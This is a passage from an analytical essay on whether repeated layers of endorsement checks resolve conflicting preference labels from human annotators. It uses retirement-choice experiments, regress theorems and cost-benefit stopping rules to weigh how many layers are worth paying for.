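The developer stopped after one review and one meta-question because she had planned no others. She could have asked the annotator every week whether he still stood by his latest answers. If he eventually stopped changing them, she might say that the checks had converged on what he wants. But convergence can mean three things, and a procedure can achieve one without the others.

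His answers *settle* at a *fixed point* if a further round of checking leaves them unchanged. They are *independent of the start* if he would have ended up with the same answers whichever labelling question he had seen first. They are *repeatable* if he reaches the same answers when he goes through the whole procedure again on another day without seeing his earlier results.

Suppose he reviews his answers until they settle on A, starts over a month later, and settles on B. His answers settled both times, but the result wasn't repeatable. Or suppose he always settles on A when he starts with helpfulness and on B when he starts with reliance. Those results are repeatable, but the developer still decides the label by choosing which comes first.

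A researcher can test whether answers settle just by running more rounds of checks. She has to assign starting questions at random to test whether the final answers depend on where people start, and bring people back later to test whether those answers last.

### Eight rounds of review

The retirement study by Benjamin and colleagues brought students back for a second session. In each session, students first made all their choices and then went through four rounds of review. The first and third rounds covered pairs of conflicting answers, and the second and fourth covered cycles. All eight rounds belong to layer 1, since students did not have to say whether they stood by their reviews.

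Among the 237 students who attended both sessions, the median number of inconsistencies fell from 6 to 2 during the first session, and the share of students with none rose from 4.0% to 23.5%. Because the study compared each frame with its neighbours, a student who changed an answer in the third frame to match the fourth could create a new conflict with the second. If students had revised at random, the total would not generally have fallen.

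When students made a fresh set of choices two to four weeks later, some of the inconsistency had returned, most clearly in the number of cycles. The average per student fell from 1.1 to 0.1 in the first session, was 0.8 at the start of the second, and then fell to 0.2. About 70% of the improvement had therefore disappeared before the second set of reviews.

Most students faced different sums of money in the second session, so they hadn't simply forgotten their old answers. They still began with fewer inconsistencies than in the first session, which Benjamin and colleagues attribute to students trying harder to avoid them. If so, some of what students learned was how to answer consistently, which they could have learned without finding out anything about their preferences.

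By the end of the second session, the median student had one inconsistency, and 33.8% had none. Over the whole study, the share of possible inconsistencies that occurred fell from 22.4% to 8.4%, and the share of possible cycles fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. A minority of students accounted for most of the remaining inconsistencies. Two thirds of students had at most two, but 14.9% had more than five. Developers who see a similar pattern should look separately at the annotators with many remaining inconsistencies, because from the average alone they would conclude that everyone is nearly done.

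Benjamin and colleagues conclude that eight rounds were not enough for choices to converge, and they don't know whether further rounds would have reduced the inconsistencies. They also review experiments in which people simply face the same risky choices several times. Later choices usually fit the standard theory better, though in some cases only if people experience the outcomes of their gambles. Substantial deviations typically remain. An annotator who never hears what happened to the traveller can't learn from the outcome.

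### Agreement between the sessions

The evidence that answers became repeatable is much weaker. Students' first answers in the two sessions agreed 68.1% of the time, and their final answers agreed 72.2% of the time. The increase is statistically significant (p < 0.0005), and Benjamin and colleagues take it as a sign that students were moving towards the same preferences in both sessions. But the increase is small. Disagreements between sessions fell by about an eighth, from 31.9% to 27.8%, while inconsistencies between frames fell by nearly two thirds over the study.

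The different sums explain some of the disagreement, since a student may reasonably take a risk for one amount and not for another. But roughly one in five students happened to face identical sums, and their final answers still agreed only 77.7% of the time, up from 72.5%.

Answers can become consistent without becoming more repeatable. In an invented example, an annotator answers five wordings of one question and picks B 70% of the time, independently each time. His answers to any one wording on two different days match with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. During a review each day, he makes all five answers match. If he copies whichever answer he sees first, his final answers on the two days still match only 58% of the time. If he goes with the majority of his five answers, he picks B 84% of the time, and his final answers match 73% of the time. Agreement between days therefore helps the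 developer tell whether a person used all of his answers in the review or just copied one.

Some of the students' increase in agreement may have come from a shift toward riskier options across the group, rather than from each student becoming more self-consistent. On the choices that Benjamin and colleagues could compare most simply, the share of students taking the riskier option rose by about 0.37 percentage points per round, or 1.5 points over four rounds. If an option's share rises from 75% to 76.5%, the chance that two different students agree rises from 62.5% to 64%. A shift of that size across all the choices would account for over a third of the 4.1-point increase. To allow for this, a developer could compare each annotator's second set of answers with both their own first set and that of a randomly chosen colleague.

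The study provides less evidence on whether final choices depend on the starting point, although its design could test this. Benjamin and colleagues randomly assigned students to see the seven frames in one order, in reverse or in a random order, so a researcher could compare the final choices of the forward and reverse groups. They report that their estimates of risk-taking and error did not vary systematically across randomised groups, such as students who saw the decision tree upside down. This is reassuring about group averages, but individual students could still have made different final choices from a different starting point.

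### The estimated fall in error

Benjamin and colleagues also estimated how much noise the reviews removed, using the three frames in which students compared whole investment plans. In their statistical model, each student has a level of risk aversion, γ, which is higher for more cautious people. Each choice has a cutoff, κ, and the student takes the safer option if

$$\ln \gamma + \varepsilon \ge \kappa$$

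Here ε is a random error, drawn afresh for each question. The variance of this error fell by roughly 70% from the first choices of the first session to the final choices of the second.

Considerable noise remained. The error applies to the logarithm of risk aversion, so the published estimates imply that a typical error (one standard deviation) multiplied or divided a student's apparent risk aversion by about 13 at the start and about 4 at the end.

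The 70% also depends on strong assumptions. The model assumes that students' real preferences follow the standard theory and that their risk aversion, measured relative to wealth, stays the same as they get richer, so it counts any departure as an error, including one that a student noticed and deliberately kept. The model also assumes that the errors in different answers are independent. A student who copies one mistaken answer into several frames breaks this assumption, and the repeated mistake then looks like part of her preference.

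The model also lets a student's risk aversion differ between sessions, so someone who settled on cautious answers in the first session and bold ones in the second could show little error in either. In principle, the model could estimate how closely a student's risk aversion in one session matched the other, which would bear directly on repeatability, but Benjamin and colleagues consider those estimates too imprecise to use. The 70% is evidence that answers were settling within each session, but it is very little evidence about whether they would settle in the same place again.

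The error fell more slowly per round in the second session, and it may have been approaching a floor above zero. But students in the first session had more time and more unrelated questions between their choices and the reviews, which may have given them a fresher perspective and made them more willing to revise.

### How many conflicts survive each layer

Higher layers could help with conflicts that repeated reviews leave open. Suppose a share *s*<sub>0</sub> of labels conflict. For each one, the developer asks the annotator which answer should count, and she asks in two wordings. If he gives the same endorsement both times, she accepts it. Otherwise she goes up a layer and asks, again in two wordings, which of his two endorsements should count. Let *s<sub>k</sub>* be the share of conflicts reaching layer *k* that this layer leaves open. After *n* layers, the share of all labels still unresolved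 is

$$R_n = s_0\, s_1\, s_2 \cdots s_n$$

If 22% of 100,000 comparisons have conflicting labels, there are 22,000 conflicts to resolve. If each layer of checks leaves 30% of the conflicts it receives unresolved, 6,600 remain after the first layer and 1,980, or about 2% of all comparisons, remain after the second.

It may seem that enough layers must eventually resolve everything, but that depends on how quickly they lose their effect. As long as no single layer resolves every conflict, the residue shrinks to zero if and only if the sum

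$$(1-s_1) + (1-s_2) + (1-s_3) + \cdots$$

grows without limit. The reason is easiest to see in logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Since ln *s<sub>k</sub>* is never greater than −(1 − *s<sub>k</sub>*), an infinite total pushes the logarithm of the residue to minus infinity, and the residue itself to zero. If the total is finite, the terms 1 − *s<sub>k</sub>* must become small. Once they are below one half, ln *s<sub>k</sub>* is at least −2(1 − *s<sub>k</sub>*), so the logarithm stays finite and some conflicts remain for ever.

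The table compares two cases in which each layer resolves a smaller share than the one before:

| Layer | Left open if *s<sub>k</sub>* = 1 − 1/(*k*+1) | Original conflicts remaining | Left open if *s<sub>k</sub>* = 1 − 1/(*k*+1)² | Original conflicts remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 89% | 67% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 94% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% | 99% | 55% |
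| Limit | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

In the second case, half of the original conflicts never go away. If 22% of labels conflicted at the start, 11% would stay unresolved no matter how many layers the developer added.

Some conflicts could well remain open permanently, because easy conflicts tend to be resolved first. Suppose that for one conflict in five, the annotator's endorsement depends on the wording at every layer, and that each layer leaves open 12.5% of the others. Layer 1 leaves 30% open overall, as in the first example. But most of the conflicts that reach layer 2 are the wording-dependent ones, so layer 2 leaves 71% of those it receives open. The residue after two layers is 4.7%, not the 2% a developer would predict by measuring layer 1 and assuming that layer 2 will do equally well, and further layers can never reduce it below 4.4%.

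The share of conflicts left open can also be tiny when the answers don't reflect the annotator's preferences at all. An annotator who tosses a coin for every question will give the same answer to two wordings half of the time, so fewer than 1% of his conflicts would remain open after seven layers. Yet if the developer repeated the whole procedure, about half of the results would change.

The formula also treats a conflict as resolved when two wordings agree, though a third might not. If a third wording contradicted a fifth of the endorsements on which the first two agreed, each layer would leave 44% of conflicts open instead of 30%, and the residue after two layers would be 4.3%. The formula also omits any bias common to all the wordings, such as the traveller's at the border. Such a bias can close conflicts at layer 1, and the low residue then makes the check look better than it is.

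### Cycles

The annotator can also answer every check clearly, under any wording, and still never settle. Suppose the developer adds a third labelling question, which asks which reply shows the user more respect, and has him compare the questions two at a time. He prefers reliance to helpfulness because a wrong answer could do harm. He prefers respect to reliance because very cautious replies treat users like children. He prefers helpfulness to respect because courtesy is no use without an answer. If he starts with helpfulness and switches in each round to the question he prefers, he moves to reliance, then respect, then back to helpfulness.

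If the number of possible answer sets is finite and the annotator always reacts to the same set in the same way, he must eventually reach a fixed point or enter a cycle like this one. The developer can detect a cycle by recording his answers after each round. In practice, people are less predictable. He might leave the cycle because he has had a new thought or is tired, and the developer can't tell which from the record alone.

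People don't necessarily find cycles absurd. Before making their choices, students in the retirement study read about a game-show winner whose preferences among three piles of prizes form a cycle. In the first session, 54.4% of the students who later returned said they could imagine feeling this way. Benjamin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.074) between this answer and the number of cycles in students' own choices.

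Their reviews removed most cycles by inviting students to rank all the options together. A ranking can't contain a cycle, so the method may hide one that the student would still show in separate comparisons. When students refused to rank, they said the options were equally good in only 15.0% of responses. They said they didn't know which option they preferred in 45.6%, and that ranking was extremely hard in 13.8%. The developer might reasonably choose at random among three equally good labelling questions, but these students mostly weren't reporting ties.

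### Two stable outcomes

Sometimes repeated checks always settle on an answer, but which answer depends on how the questioning began. Suppose the annotator's careful analysis favours reply B while his immediate feeling favours A, and the developer asks which of the two should count. If an interviewer begins by asking for reasons, the annotator starts thinking analytically, and analysis seems to him the obvious way to decide. If the interviewer instead begins by asking which reply felt right, he trusts his feelings about what should count too. In both cases he uses an approach to judge itself and endorses it, so he can keep endorsing it through any number of further checks.

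A small model shows how a slight difference at the start can grow. Before each check, the annotator recalls three considerations. Each is analytical with probability *x*, and otherwise it is a feeling. He sides with the majority, so the probability that he endorses analysis is

$$f(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3$$

Suppose that the more likely he is to endorse analysis in one round, the more often analytical considerations come to mind in the next, so that *f(x)* becomes the new *x*. Two nearby starting points then lead to opposite conclusions:

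| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts slightly analytical | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Starts slightly intuitive | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Both 0 and 1 are stable fixed points. There is a third at 0.5, but any small deviation from it grows with each round.

Different starts are certain to lead to the same place if every round shrinks the distance between them by at least a fixed proportion. In symbols, there must be a number *c* below 1 such that

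$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le c\,|x - y|$$

for every pair of starting points. The model above fails this test in its first round, when the gap grows from 20 points to about 30. A developer can look for the same warning sign by starting two random groups of annotators on different labelling questions. If 62% of one group and 34% of the other endorse reliance at first, and each round halves the gap, the 28-point difference falls to 3.5 points after three rounds. If the gap holds steady or widens, more rounds of the same kind are unlikely to remove the influence of the first question. Even a closing gap is only evidence about the groups.

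### Deciding how to decide

Economists met a similar regress when they tried to describe people who can't work out their best choice. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, discusses a person who can take $100 or a sum that depends on a 500-digit number, for example nothing if the number is prime and $200 if it isn't. He could guess or try to calculate. But he may not know which method of calculation to use, so he could first study methods, and then he would have to decide how to study them. An economist who assumes that he picks the best method faces the same difficulty again, because he may not be able to work out which method is best.

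Lipman looks for a complete set of options. He starts with the two original choices and adds every way of learning more about them, then every way of learning more about those additions, and so on. The set is a fixed point when it already contains every way the person could reduce his uncertainty about anything in it, so there is no further level to add. The person then takes whichever option looks best to him.

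Such a set exists under fairly weak conditions, but even an endless series of numbered levels doesn't generally produce it. A person could plan to use a method from level 1, then one from level 2, and so on without end. Because this plan draws on every level, it belongs to none of them. Lipman has to add it at a new level after all the numbered ones, where it raises new questions. He therefore continues the sequence *transfinitely*, beyond every whole number, and proves that it eventually stops growing. The numbered levels are enough under stricter assumptions, including a limit on how many steps a calculation can take.

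The proof limits how many levels of uncertainty a single calculation can draw on, though the limit can be enormous. It also requires that new options leave the person's view of the existing ones unchanged. Lipman finds this reasonable because the economist adds the options on paper and the person doesn't go through the sequence of additions himself.

The developer can't say the same, because she actually asks the annotator each question, and a question can change his mind about earlier ones. Students in the retirement study often gave this as their reason for revising. New options can influence people similarly, as in the attraction effect.

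Even when the conditions hold, we can learn little from the result about what a person really wants. The proof doesn't show how to construct the set, and the option that looks best to the person may be a poor one. Some doubt also always remains, because no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

The person's first impressions may also depend on how he encounters the problem. Lipman gives the example of a player choosing from a table of 45,000 strategies. The player will probably notice if the first strategy is worse than the second whatever happens, but he may not notice if the better one is in row 20,000. Lipman expects "all sorts of framing effects" for this reason. Two wordings could therefore give the annotator different first impressions and lead him to choose differently, even after the regress had reached its fixed point.

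### Layers of compromise

The same regress arises in philosophy when someone is unsure which rule to follow, unsure how to deal with that uncertainty, and so on. A theorem shows that the regress can still converge to a single number, even if the person is never certain of any rule.

Suppose the annotator scores reply A at 80 for helpfulness and 20 for reliance, on a common scale, and considers both scores equally relevant. He is torn between two rules for combining them. One takes the average, and the more cautious one takes the point halfway between the average and the lowest score. At layer 1, the rules give 50 and 35. He gives each rule an even chance of being right, so at layer 2 he applies the same two rules to 50 and 35, and he continues in this way:

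| Layer | Average rule | Cautious rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| 2 | 42.5 | 38.75 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 40.6 | 39.7 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 40.2 | 39.9 | 0.2 |

The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size at each layer, and both columns approach 40. The annotator never finds out which rule is right, but the two rules eventually give almost the same result.

This version of the theorem needs several conditions:

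- All the scores are on one numerical scale.
- The person considers only a finite number of rules, and each gives a result for every possible set of scores.
- A small change in the scores never makes a rule's result jump.
- The same rules are in play at every layer, with the same probabilities.
- Every rule compromises, so when the scores below it differ, its result lies strictly between the lowest and the highest.

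Without the third and fourth conditions, the gap may never close at the numbered layers, and the proof then has to continue through transfinite layers, as in Lipman's case.

An annotator can easily break the requirement that every rule compromise. For example, one who thinks a chatbot should never risk stranding a traveller may hold that only the lowest score counts. If he gives this rule any weight at every layer, and gives the average rule the rest, the result converges to 20. With a weight of 1%, it takes about 69 further layers to get halfway there from 50, so the developer would never see the effect in practice. If he also gives some weight to a rule that only the highest score counts, the range stays at 20 to 80 at every layer.

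Real annotators probably also fail several of the other conditions. Few could say how many points of helpfulness are worth a point of reliance. The students who didn't know which option they preferred had no rule that covered every case. And an annotator who would average the scores of two replies might not think of averaging two views about how to combine scores.

The theorem also takes the person's confidence in each rule as given, but the wording of a question could affect it. Suppose the annotator gives the average rule an 80% chance of being right when the developer asks which rule to keep, and a 20% chance when she asks which to drop. The same calculation leads to 45 in the first case and about 36.7 in the second. If reply B scores 42 either way, the annotator ends up preferring A under one wording and B under the other. Adding more layers won't bring the two results together, and the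 developer will discover the conflict only if she tries both wordings.

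## How many layers are worth their cost

Another layer of endorsement checks may not be worth paying for, even if it settles some conflicts. Each extra question costs the developer money, and annotators give less useful answers as they tire.

### Time, money and fatigue

Benjamin and colleagues paid students $40.25 per session. The survey took an average of 73 minutes for the first group, 64 for the second, and 53 when members of the second group came back a few weeks later. In an average session, a returning student made 37 choices and saw about 40 review screens. That is roughly 50 cents per answer, including pay for the time spent on training and questionnaires. Benjamin and colleagues think their procedure is probably too long for financial advice and suggest developing a shorter one.

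Just over half of those review screens were placebo reviews. Their share grew between rounds because the researchers drew them from answers that already agreed, and students had more of those after each round. Nielsen and Rehbeck left out placebo reviews because they expected them to tire people. A developer could compromise by giving placebo reviews to a random tenth of her annotators.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants still showed some signs of fatigue. Sessions lasted about an hour and paid $14 on average. Participants faced an average of six reviews, and as many as 22. They left 31% of conflicts unchanged at their first chance to revise and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.148). In the version where declining a rule cost $1, the share left unchanged rose from 33% to 65% (p < 0.001).

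Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this larger rise to the greater number of reviews. Most of the extra reviews concerned absurd rules. Conflicts with real axioms numbered 468 in both versions, while conflicts with their opposites rose from 124 to 262. Fatigue seems a better explanation than the possibility that someone who accepts a rule to save a dollar may also consider it only mostly right and see no need to resolve a conflict with it. That would have raised the figure at the first review too, where the two versions were almost equal.

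### Whether people would pay to reconsider

Nielsen and Rehbeck also asked people to rank the axioms they had accepted against a payment of $1. Participants who ranked an axiom above the dollar gave up the money for the chance to be paid according to their revised choices, and 46% of participants did this for at least one axiom. A dollar was a high price, because the lotteries within a question differed in expected value by just under $1.75 on average.

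For single axioms, the share was 43% to 48%, presumably counting only people who had accepted the axiom. These figures are so close to the 46% that mostly the same people must have paid for every axiom. They may have liked the idea of revising in general without considering each rule.

The ranking only affected which choices the researchers might pay out, and didn't let anyone skip the reviews. So the 46% is the share of people who wanted their revised answers to count, and we can't tell from it how many would have given up time to revise them.

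### How many levels people can answer

The questions get harder to follow with each layer. At layer 3, the developer has to ask the annotator which of his answers about his answers about the two labelling questions should count, and most people would need to read that question twice.

The closest thing to a test of layer 2 comes from the participants who had accepted both an axiom and its opposite and then had to compare the two. Most dropped only the opposite, so people can evidently answer a question about their own endorsements when one option is absurd. There seems to be no comparable experiment at layer 3.

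In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, Mongin (2000) discusses the objection that beyond some level, people can no longer define their options. He replies that the objection treats a regress as a series of stages that somebody has to go through. In an endorsement check, somebody does have to go through them, so the objection has more force here.

The developer can test how many layers her own annotators can follow. She could describe an invented colleague whose preferences are clear at every layer and ask an annotator which label that colleague would want. If the annotator does no better than chance at layer 3, she has no reason to pay for answers about his own preferences at that layer.

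### A stopping rule

Suppose some conflicts remain, and the developer would settle each one by tossing a coin if she didn't add another layer. If settling a conflict correctly is worth *v* to her, the coin toss is worth *v*/2 per conflict, because it is right half of the time.

Now suppose she adds a layer that leaves a share *s* of the conflicts open and is right about a share *a* of those it settles. She still tosses a coin for the rest, so the value per conflict becomes

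$$v\left[(1-s)\,a + \frac{s}{2}\right]$$

Subtracting *v*/2 gives the gain from the layer. If each question costs *c* and she asks it in two wordings, the layer is worth adding when

$$v\,(1-s)\left(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) > 2c$$

With *v* = $10, *c* = $0.50, *s* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.8, the gain is $2.10 and the cost is $1.00, so she should go on. If the next layer leaves 60% of conflicts open and is right 60% of the time, the gain is $0.40, so she should stop. If annotators answer at random, *a* is 0.5 and the gain is zero, no matter how many conflicts the layer appears to settle.

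The rule can also be turned round to show how accurate a layer has to be:

$$a > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2c}{v(1-s)}$$

The table applies this to the shares of conflicts that people left open in the two experiments, with the same values for *v* and *c*:

| Review | Conflicts left open | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Rehbeck, first review | 31% | 64% |
| Nielsen and Rehbeck, last review | 40% | 67% |
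| Nielsen and Rehbeck, $1 version, first review | 33% | 65% |
| Nielsen and Rehbeck, $1 version, last review | 65% | 79% |
| Benjamin and colleagues, conflicting pairs | 54% | 72% |
| Benjamin and colleagues, cycles | 27% | 64% |

Fatigue therefore makes a layer harder to justify even if it doesn't make the answers less accurate. The real requirement would be somewhat higher, because both studies used only one wording for each conflict, and requiring two wordings to agree would leave more conflicts unresolved.

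The $10 needs a justification too. If the developer can buy a fresh comparison for a dollar, correcting one ordinary label is unlikely to be worth $10. Even a perfectly accurate layer gains only *v*(1 − *s*)/2 per conflict, so with *s* = 0.3 and questions at 50 cents, it can't pay for itself when *v* is below about $2.86. Extra layers are much easier to justify for general rules than for single labels, because an endorsement that decides the labels for a thousand similar pairs could easily be worth more than $10.

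The developer may also have a better fallback than a coin flip. If her usual method of settling conflicts is right 70% of the time, including on the conflicts the layer would settle, she should replace the one half in the rule with 0.7. The gain in the first example then falls to $0.70, and she should stop there.

### Rare conflicts and fixed costs

The number of remaining conflicts does not affect whether a layer is worth its cost, because the developer pays for questions only about those conflicts. If half as many conflicts reach a layer, its total gain and total cost both halve.

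This changes once she counts the cost of designing the layer. She has to write the questions, test their wording and program the screens. If *M* conflicts reach the layer and the design costs *F*, the layer pays when

$$M\left[v\,(1-s)\left(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) - 2c\right] > F$$

In the earlier example of 100,000 comparisons, 6,600 conflicts reached layer 2 and 1,980 would have reached layer 3. At a net gain of $1.10 per conflict, layer 2 brings in $7,260 and layer 3 would bring in only $2,178. If each layer costs $5,000 to design, the developer should add layer 2 and stop. That design cost is plausible, since testing the wording of a single question on 4,000 annotators would alone cost about $2,000.

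The rule also ignores what later layers might achieve. Let *V<sub>k</sub>* be the net value per conflict of going on to layer *k* and continuing for as long as it pays. Leaving design costs aside,

$$V_k = v\,(1-s_k)\left(a_k-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) - 2c + s_k \max(0,\,V_{k+1})$$

Suppose layer 2 gains $0.80 per conflict at a cost of $1.00 and leaves half of its conflicts open, and layer 3 would make a net gain of $1.10 on each of those. Layer 2 loses $0.20 by itself, but layer 3 then adds $0.55 on average, so the two layers together are worth adding. The developer can find the best plan by working backwards from the highest layer she would consider. Working backwards usually won't change her decision, because the conflicts that reach a high layer tend to be the hardest ones, and the annotator is more tired by then.

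### Estimating accuracy without a true answer

The most difficult number to find is *a*, since nobody can look up what the annotator really wants. One method is to run the same check twice, some weeks apart. If each result is right with probability *a*, and the errors are independent, the two results agree with probability

$$g = a^2 + (1-a)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{1+\sqrt{2g-1}}{2}$$

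For the retirement study, the solution with *a* above one half gives accuracies of 80% for first answers and 83% for final ones, based on agreement between sessions of 68.1% and 72.2%. By this measure, all the reviews in a session raised accuracy by only about three percentage points. At $10 per correct choice, that is worth about $12 over 37 choices, while 40 review screens at 50 cents each cost about $20. Without the placebo reviews, the cost would have been about $10, slightly less than the benefit.

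These estimates are rough, partly because most students saw different sums of money in the two sessions. The formula also overstates average accuracy when some questions are much harder than others. And an annotator who always prefers the longer reply will give the same answers both times, so the developer would count his bias as accuracy.

To catch such a bias, she can compare three measures that are unlikely to share it. For example, she could use the annotator's endorsement, his choice after a review a week later, and the reply he acts on when he has the same problem himself. If their errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, then for any two of the measures, *i* and *j*,

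$$2g_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1)$$

Three measures give three such equations, which is enough to find all three accuracies. If the endorsement and the review agree 68% of the time, and each agrees with his own behaviour 62% of the time, then the endorsement and the review are each right 80% of the time and the behaviour is right 70% of the time. The developer doesn't have to treat any of the three as the truth. But if long replies bias all three measures, she will still overestimate their accuracy.

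She can also include some conflicts that have a known answer, such as a choice between two replies, one of which contains a made-up rule about permits. These take little effort to add and help her spot careless annotators, but they are easier than real conflicts, so accuracy on them is probably an upper limit on accuracy on real ones.

### Cheaper substitutes

Checking all 22,000 conflicts in the example would cost $22,000, at a dollar each. The developer could instead check a random 400 for $400. Suppose that 68% of the conflicts settled in this sample favour reliance, and that the check is right 80% of the time. Reliance must then be the right answer in 80% of cases, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so she would be right 80% of the time if she chose it for every conflict. The full check would be right only 71% of the time, because it fails to settle 30% of conflicts and these are decided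 by a coin flip.

The sample works this well only because most annotators want the same thing. If they were evenly split, she would learn almost nothing from it about any one conflict. A blanket rule is also less fair than its accuracy suggests, because its errors always fall on the annotators who prefer helpfulness. She should at least sample permits and soup recipes separately, so that she has a chance of detecting an exception for low stakes.

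Another way to save money is to check only the conflicts that could change a decision. If five annotators vote on each pair and the majority decides, one annotator's conflict matters only when the other four are split two against two. This happens 37.5% of the time if each of them is equally likely to pick A or B, and about 15% of the time if each picks A with 80% probability. The saving mostly disappears if a researcher trains on the share of votes, because every vote then has some effect. But she can train a small reward model on the labels from each wording and see whether the two models rank different replies first. If they rarely do, she can leave most of the conflicts unchecked.

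Resolving conflicts between options that the annotator considers equally good also has little value. A developer can keep these conflicts out of layer 2 by offering "equally good" as an answer at layer 1.

Improving the first question has a fixed cost but reduces conflicts in every later batch of labels. If a $2,000 rewrite lowers the conflict rate from 22% to 15%, it saves $7,000 in checks on 100,000 comparisons. The developer has to test the new question, because answers to a simpler wording won't necessarily be closer to people's revised answers, as the retirement study showed. A lower conflict rate can also just mean that her two wordings now share a slant.

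The developer may also be able to ask fewer questions. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that researchers could impose transitivity, since students' revised choices contained almost no cycles. An annotator ranking five replies would then need at most seven comparisons instead of all ten. However, the developer could no longer notice a cycle that the annotator really means.

Finally, she can record the uncertainty in a soft label. This takes no annotator time and avoids recording an arbitrary choice as a preference. The reward model learns less from a soft label than from a correct resolution, but that may be acceptable when the conflict is minor.

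### Deciding how much to spend on deciding

The stopping rule needs estimates, which cost money, and the developer would need further estimates to work out how much to spend on them. *Cognitive Economics*, an economist's notes on limited thinking capacity, credits Conlisk's *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996) with emphasising this regress. According to the notes, working out how long to spend on a decision is almost always harder than making it.

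Mongin illustrates the problem with a simple firm, in a model he adapted from a 1988 paper with Walliser. The firm's best output depends on the wage, and it pays programmers that same wage to calculate the output. Once the firm counts their pay, a simpler calculation may be better. But finding the best calculation also costs money. At each level, the firm counts the costs of the level below but leaves out the costs of the current level.

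Mongin calls such a regress harmless if all levels beyond some point lead to the same decision, but this need not happen. Suppose a plan costs more if it covers more possible outputs, and the firm would want different outputs at different wages. For any particular wage, a plan that names a single output gives the same result more cheaply, so it replaces the full plan. The firm now needs a method for picking the right single-output plan at each wage, and the same argument applies to that method, and so on without end. Mongin acknowledges that this result depends on what one assumes about costs.

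The developer has one advantage, because she makes the decision once for thousands of conflicts. For $400, she can run a pilot that checks 200 conflicts twice, a week apart. Suppose the check settles 70% of them each time, and 68% of the roughly 98 conflicts settled both times get the same answer. The estimated accuracy is 80%, but with so few conflicts it could be anywhere from about 71% to 87%. Even at 71%, the layer gains about $1.47 per conflict and costs $1.00. Over 22,000 conflicts, the net gain is about $10,000, which is twice the assumed design cost.

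A larger pilot would make the estimate more precise without changing her decision, so she doesn't need to run one or work out its ideal size. Lin (2014) observes that people do stop such a regress in daily life, and that the problem is to explain what makes stopping rational. She seems to have reason enough to stop, since no plausible result of further study would change what she does.

If the range had included values at which the layer loses money, more data might have been worth buying, but only if it cost less than she stood to lose by deciding wrongly. Several pilots in a row could be inconclusive, so she should also set a limit on pilot spending in advance, perhaps 5% of the labelling budget. The 5% is a guess, and it would cost money to find a better figure.
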